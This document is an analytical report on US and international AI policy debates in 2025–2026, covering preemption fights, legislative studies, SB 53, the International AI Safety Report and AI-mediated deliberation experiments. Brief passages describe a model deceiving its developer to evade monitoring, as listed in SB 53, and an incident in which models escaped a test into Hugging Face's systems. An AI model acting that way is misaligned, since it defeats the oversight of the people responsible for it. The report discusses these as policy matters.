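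A much broader coalition formed in 2025 to stop federal preemption, a rule that would block states from making their own AI laws. In May the House of Representatives passed, by a single vote, a huge budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known the clause was there. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the clause so that states would risk losing federal broadband money if they regulated AI.

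The opponents agreed on little else. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to keep her state's law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. Child-safety groups wanted rules for chatbots, Republican governors wanted to keep their states' powers, and AI safety advocates wanted states to be able to pass laws like SB 53. Blackburn and Cruz briefly agreed on a five-year version with exceptions, but she withdrew her support after other opponents objected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

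There was less agreement than the vote suggests. Cruz voted to remove his own clause, presumably because he knew he had lost, so the 99 senators can't all have disliked preemption. The coalition also had no shared argument, and it could block the clause without agreeing on what should replace it. Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, says its members ranged from "artists in Nashville to doomers on War Room", Steve Bannon's podcast, and that a vague dislike of Cruz or the moratorium was enough to unite them.

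This case suggests that shallow or confused debate does not always favour the AI companies. The House had accepted a major change with almost no discussion, and a noisy public quarrel led the Senate to reverse it.

After that defeat, supporters of preemption tried and failed to put it into the annual defence bill that autumn. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order set up a group of government lawyers to challenge them in court, directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones and put some of the states' broadband funding at risk. It also called for a proposal for a national law that would leave some subjects, including child safety, to the states.

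A president can't repeal a state law by order, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act later the same month. But the order could still discourage states that want to avoid an expensive lawsuit. It also shows the limits of a coalition like the one in July, which needed to persuade a majority of senators but could do little about a president who had already made up his mind.

In 2026 the super PAC network Leading the Future was still campaigning for a national law to override the states, so the order evidently hadn't given the industry everything it wanted. The Democrats' victory in the November midterms probably makes a broad override harder to pass. According to Leicht, the coalition began to split once the debate turned to what Congress should do instead.

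### Do legislators follow what the public says about AI?

These cases involve a handful of decisions. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, used a much larger dataset to study whether members of Congress talk more about AI after the public does, and whether the way the public talks about it matters.

Schiff collected about 4.9 million tweets from 2017 to 2019 that used the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. Schiff then used lists of keywords to sort these tweets and articles into three frames, or ways of presenting the subject. The innovation frame was about economic growth, the ethics frame about harms such as bias and threats to safety, and the competition frame about rivalry with countries such as China. A tweet or article could belong to more than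 one frame.

Schiff then counted each week's messages and used statistical models designed for data in which one week resembles the last. The table shows how many more AI tweets members of Congress sent in a week when public tweeting was one standard deviation higher, a fairly large but not unusual increase.

| Frame | Usual tweets per week by Congress | Extra tweets | Increase | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
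| All AI tweets | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Congress had much less effect on the public, with an increase of only 2.4%. A second model, which included the newspaper and looked at effects in later weeks, gave similar results, with public attention accounting for about 9% or 10% of the variation in how much Congress tweeted about AI. Schiff concludes that the public leads legislators' attention to AI in general and as an economic subject, but has no special influence when it talks about ethics.

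The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The estimates for innovation and ethics are so close that the difference could easily be due to chance. Also, the share of Congress's AI tweets that discussed ethics rose from almost none to about half over the three years, while the public's interest in ethics rose only from 5% or 6% to 8%. Congress's interest in ethics therefore came from somewhere else, perhaps from researchers and campaign groups.

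A news event could prompt both groups to tweet in the same week, so Schiff warns against treating the results as proof of cause and effect. People who tweet with #AI are also an unrepresentative sample of the public, and probably include many who sell AI products or invest in them. Tweets about a subject may not lead to laws. The study measured how much people talked about each subject, not whether they gave good reasons, so it can't show that better arguments would have had more influence. It also ended three years before ChatGPT was released.

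### Should campaigners make AI a bigger issue?

If public attention does influence legislators, people who want stricter rules have to decide whether to seek it. For most of the period since 2014, AI has had low salience, meaning it has mattered little to voters or politicians compared with other issues.

Leicht warns that campaigners may regret getting voters to care a great deal about AI. He expects voters to then blame AI for things it may not have caused. If unemployment rises for any reason, for example, politicians will attribute it to AI. Support for an AI law will then depend on the economy and the national mood, and hardly at all on the law's merits. Politicians will also fit AI into their existing messages, so an opponent of big corporations will present it as another corporate abuse.

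Leicht's example is a bill by the left-wing politicians Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Safety advocates helped interest them in the subject, but he considers the resulting bill incoherent and says that even sympathizers defend it mainly as a way to "send a message".

Leicht thinks some AI policies need public attention. Large-scale help for people who lose their jobs to AI would be so expensive that it could pass only with strong public demand, so he thinks campaigners should have good proposals ready when that demand arises. But he thinks specialists from industry and the safety camp should negotiate international treaties and rules for frontier models before most voters are paying attention, because a slightly wrong version of either could do more harm than good. He suggests both sides could use their political spending to persuade candidates to talk about something else.

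Trippenbach and colleagues argue the opposite. They say that established interests decide policy when the public isn't paying attention, and that on AI those interests are rich companies and an administration friendly to them. In their view, only public demand can overcome these interests. They point to earlier campaigns on civil rights, climate and guns, and to nearly 300 American interest groups that researchers have credited with a change in policy since 1945. However, a list of successes doesn't show how many campaigns failed.

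They don't recommend campaigning on extinction, because messages about it did worst in their test. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of 18 messages and picked the one most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about mental health did badly, mostly because of one about an AI therapist.

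This method ranks messages against one another, so it can't show whether any of them would get people to act. In the accompanying group discussions, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw jobs as a political issue, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

The next step in the argument is the least certain. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about, say, a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot will lead to testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, and that these will also protect people from catastrophes. They compare this with how separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy. But they accept that a campaign could instead end, as Leicht would expect, with age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about biological weapons.

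Quiet policymaking also faces a democratic objection. If AI could change everyone's work and put everyone's life at risk, it seems wrong for a few specialists to settle the rules while trying to keep voters from noticing. Leicht admits that this worries him, but replies that people elect representatives to work on hard problems and can judge the results at the next presidential election.

That fairly describes how most laws get made, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Voters can judge only what they know about, and they would be judging after companies and officials had built their plans around the new rules. Leicht also argues that quiet talks wouldn't simply give the industry what it wants, because the safety camp is well funded and has good access in Washington. He may be right about the safety camp, but call-centre workers, illustrators and people wrongly arrested because of facial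 recognition have no comparable access, and public attention is often the only influence they have.

A legislature could partly answer the objection by doing careful work in public. California did something like this in 2025, when the expert group published a draft, invited comments and revised it. Few voters followed the process, though it was open to anyone.

### The cases side by side

The table includes two cases described earlier, the Take It Down Act on intimate images and the 2026 order on reviews of frontier models. Nobody has scored these debates with a tool like the Discourse Quality Index, so the entries for tone and salience are rough judgments.

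| Case | Tone | Salience | Outcome | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Hostile, with several false claims | High in the AI industry, probably low among voters | Passed, then vetoed | Heavy duties; powerful opponents close to the governor |
| California bill on AI discrimination, 2024 | Less heated | Lower | Failed | Opposition from nearly 100 companies |
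| Take It Down Act, 2025 | Mostly friendly | Moderate | Became law | Obvious victims and few opponents |
| Federal block on state AI laws, July 2025 | Loud and confused | Fairly high | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 | States defending their powers |
| SB 53, 2025 | Calmer, after an expert report | Lower than for SB 1047 | Became law | Much lighter duties |
| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Partisan | Moderate | Signed | The president could act alone |
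| Order on reviews of frontier models, June 2026 | Divided | High in Washington | Signed | A new model that could find software flaws |

Hostile or confused debate came before a defeat for AI regulation in 2024 and before a defeat for its opponents in 2025. Calmer debate came before two bills that became law and one that failed. Tone alone therefore can't predict the result, though it might matter when a vote is close or a governor is undecided. The cases fit Leicht's view that loud campaigns are better at stopping measures than at writing them, but they include only one clear example of a loud campaign that won.

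Seven cases are also far too few to separate the effect of tone from the effect of a bill's cost, and all seven are well known, so they exclude bills that failed unnoticed. American states consider hundreds of AI bills every year. A researcher could score the quality of debate in hearings on a large sample of them before the final votes, then compare the outcomes of bills that had similar duties and opponents but different scores.

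## What has been tried to improve the debate?

People have tried to fix at least four problems in the debate about AI risk: hostility between the camps, ignorance of the evidence, repetition of old arguments, and politicians' loss of interest. Fixing one may do nothing for the others. In the eight-week adversarial collaboration of 2023, for example, each side learned the other's arguments, but their estimates of the risk hardly changed.

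### Agreeing on a policy but not on the reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suggested that people worried about present harms and people worried about advanced AI make "incompletely theorized agreements". The term comes from constitutional law and describes agreements in which people back the same decision for different reasons and leave those reasons unsettled. For example, governments with very different philosophies approved the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 without agreeing on where rights come from. This approach suits the AI debate because the disagreement is unlikely to be resolved soon and somebody has to act anyway.

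Stix and Maas feared that politicians who watched experts quarrel would treat them as rival interest groups. They thought this had happened in nanotechnology, where a public dispute in 2003 between two leading figures, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, turned the field into a caricature. The scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few agreed goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited those defences. The worry is reasonable, but a few hand-picked cases can't show that united experts usually succeed.

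Incident reporting is a good example of how such an agreement could work, though it isn't among the four policy areas they proposed. Suppose a law requires AI companies to tell the state about serious accidents. A safety researcher may want the reports because a small failure of control could be an early sign of a large one. A union may want them so that companies can't hide the harm they do. A security official may want to hear quickly about stolen models. All three can support the law without taking a position on whether superintelligence is coming, and they can keep arguing about that after the law passes.

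California's SB 53, which contained a rule like this, had a mixed group of supporters. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists the Service Employees International Union, the watchdog Tech Oversight California and several groups that fear AI could go rogue. They supported the bill even after legislators had weakened it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered.

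The reporting rule was also narrower than the word "incident" suggests. An analysis of the July 2025 version by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists four kinds of incident:

- somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves;
- a catastrophic risk, meaning one of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, comes true;
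- a developer loses control of a model and this causes injury or damage;
- a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this.

A wrongful arrest or a biased hiring program would not normally count under California's rule, so the rule did little for people who care most about those harms. Stix and Maas had warned that a sloppy agreement might rest on broad principles that conceal disagreement, and advised people to agree on specific measures instead. California's measure was specific, but it mostly addressed one camp's concerns.

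The approach has still spread. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish safety plans, with similar bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts.

The coalition that defeated the federal block on state AI laws in July 2025 was broader but soon began to split. Stix and Maas had predicted that some of these agreements would be brittle, because the members never work out where their agreement ends. The Californian groups had a written bill to support, while the members of the national coalition agreed only on opposing the federal block. Two cases are too few to prove that this is why the national coalition began to split.

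Even a lasting agreement doesn't improve anyone's reasoning. Stix and Maas acknowledge that such an agreement could cut short a conversation that would have led both camps to prefer a different policy.

### A shared account of the evidence

A better remedy for ignorance and repetition might be an agreed statement of what is known, so that each new hearing doesn't start from the beginning. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned one, the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and a team of more than 30 people writes it. Over 100 experts contribute, including advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026. It recommends no policies, but each section sets out what has changed since the previous edition and what evidence is still missing.

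The contributors include people who disagree in public. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, is in the writing group. His co-author Arvind Narayanan is a senior adviser, as is Geoffrey Hinton.

The first report, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), set the rules for handling disagreement. Writers have to say where experts agree, and where and why they don't. The chair looks for consensus among the countries' advisers and makes the final decision if there is none. Advisers who still object can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. This gives a lot of power to the chair, Bengio, who argued in the 2023 Munk debate that AI research poses an existential threat. A sceptic could reasonably worry about that, though the second edition is cautious on the subject, concluding that current systems lack the abilities needed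 to escape human control with no clear way for people to regain it.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a different procedure for a separate United Nations panel. An advisory council would aim for consensus but could approve a report by a two-thirds vote. The report could include notes of dissent. This procedure would limit the chair's power but also let governments' political interests influence the wording.

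The second edition leaves out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the first covered, to concentrate on risks from the most capable models. It refers readers to the UN panel, among others, for broader coverage. The narrower scope makes the report easier to keep up to date, but gives people in the ethics camp less reason to treat it as common ground. The United States, which supported the first edition, did not support the second.

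At least one legislature has used the report. The California committee's analysis of SB 53 quotes the first edition on the complaint that evidence about AI risk is too limited to justify regulation. The passage says that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. That summary is fair and supports neither side. The quotation doesn't show that the report changed any votes. The committee approved the bill 10 to 0, and the state Senate had already passed an earlier version 37 to 0.

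A yearly report on AI soon goes out of date. A few months after the second edition appeared, OpenAI's models got out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. In September, the 40-member UN panel, which Bengio also co-chairs, published a short brief on the incident. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) found that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together in a real system. The brief doesn't contradict the February report, because people stopped the models and the panel did not predict a severe loss of control. But a legislator who relied on the February report alone would have missed important evidence.

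Both bodies resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) cites climate change as a reason to think a shared scientific picture is an important first step toward collective action. The IPCC published major assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2007. American voters still divided by party over global warming, though nobody can say whether the split would have been worse without the assessments.

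The IPCC writes its reports mainly for governments, not the public, and its early assessments helped governments negotiate climate treaties. Officials could learn a lot from a similar report on AI even if most voters kept taking their views from party leaders.

### Changing the conversation itself

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls try to help the public directly. Organizers choose people more or less at random, brief them, give them time to talk, and then ask what they think. In October 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held online discussions with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States on how chatbots should behave. In early 2024 the Belgian government asked 60 randomly chosen residents to spend three weekends discussing the future of AI in Europe. Neither exercise was mainly about catastrophic risk, and neither Meta nor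 the Belgian government had to follow the participants' advice. Such exercises can inform the people who take part, but nearly everyone else misses the discussion.

Chatbots could reach far more people. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a surprising conversation makes people less hostile. They asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to choose a political issue and describe their view of it. Each person then exchanged up to four rounds of messages with a chatbot that spoke as a member of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how warmly they felt toward each party from 0 to 100. The gap between their ratings of the two parties, a measure of affective polarization, averaged 47.5 points at the start.

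The table compares each group with people whose chatbot belonged to their own party and agreed with them.

| Chatbot | Change in the gap (points) | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Willingness to have more such discussions (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own party, disagreed | −3.1 | −0.80 | −0.23 |
| Other party, agreed | −5.3 | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.0 | −0.71 | −0.82 |

A chatbot from the other party that agreed with participants shrank the gap most, mostly because participants felt warmer toward that party. When a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them, the gap shrank mainly because participants liked their own party less, which isn't obviously an improvement. The effect in the last row disappeared when the researchers counted only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. None of the conversations made people's own views on the issue noticeably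 more or less extreme. The differences in the gap had disappeared when researchers checked at least four weeks later.

Less hostility also didn't mean better discussion. Participants gave the fullest and most responsive answers to a chatbot from the other party that disagreed with them, the kind they were least willing to talk to again. The method might work less well on AI risk than on an issue like gun control, because many voters don't know where the parties stand on AI, so an opponent who agreed with them would surprise them less.

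Preparing people before they talk to each other looks more promising for the quality of reasoning. In the October 2026 experiment by Li and colleagues, the chatbot asked participants what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason, without taking a position. About 62% of the coached groups then scored higher than the typical video group on the Discourse Quality Index. The coached groups led by about 0.3 standard deviations overall and by 0.38 when both sides were present, but had no clear lead in one-sided groups. People who answered similar questions alone in writing did no better than the video groups, and their views were slightly more extreme after the exercise.

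The result is weakened because the same model, Google's Gemma 4, both coached the participants and scored their messages. If the coaching led people to write in a style the model scores highly, their scores could rise without any real improvement. The researchers' comparison with human scores covered too few messages to rule out a small bias toward coached participants.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of using AI to gather people's views on how to divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety. Each of the 746 participants used all three methods, on different topics. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and then argued on their behalf. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking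 part directly, 6.9 for being represented by an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. Participants rated being represented by an agent about as fair as speaking for themselves.

The study's headline figure, that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, comes from one of three measures of satisfaction. The same calculation gives about 58% and 40% on the other two. Even the "direct" discussion included no other people, and participants split evenly when asked to compare having an agent with a discussion among humans. The study measured how people felt about the process but didn't judge whether the budgets were sensible.

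Many people will object to AI systems mediating a debate about AI. The companies that make these systems have a stake in the outcome (Google DeepMind researchers co-wrote both of the last two studies), and small design choices can change the result without anybody noticing. In 5,947 discussions between agents representing simulated people, Anthis and colleagues found that agents had more influence if they were told to write at length or cooperate less, if they spoke later, or if they ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rather than one of four rival models. About 80% of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

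The agents were also too agreeable. When the researchers first asked them to write policies in words, the agents agreed at the earliest possible point in every discussion. An assembly that agreed that quickly would be a poor way to find out what divides the public. To get real disagreement, the researchers switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another.

This objection is weaker against Li and colleagues' chatbot, which only asked questions before people talked among themselves. Its users changed their minds about as much overall as everyone else did. A public body could also publish such a chatbot's instructions and run it on a model that outsiders can inspect.

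### Institutions that last

Better conversations won't keep a government interested in AI risk, but a permanent body with its own staff and budget can carry on when ministers turn to something else. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes an agreement for Britain to provide the report's secretariat until countries agree on a long-term home. The British institute that does this has since gone through changes of government and name, but it still supplied nine of the 14 secretariat staff for the 2026 edition. The report therefore continued, though it didn't hold politicians' attention. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the summit that showcased it as a shift away from AI safety toward spreading and using the technology.

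How well an institution survives an election depends partly on how it was set up. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, as any president can do with a predecessor's order. SB 53 is a statute, so a new governor of California couldn't cancel it alone, but could leave the responsible offices short of staff, and Congress could still override it. The UN panel depends on the General Assembly, so no single country's election can abolish it, but it can't make a government act.

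A law can also require politicians to revisit a subject. Under SB 53, companies report serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the state's technology department must advise the legislature every year on which developers the law should cover. The Assembly committee's July 2025 amendments also called for a yearly public summary of the incident reports, with names removed. Such a summary would partly answer the democratic objection to quiet policymaking and, if detailed enough, give people on every side a record of what had gone wrong.
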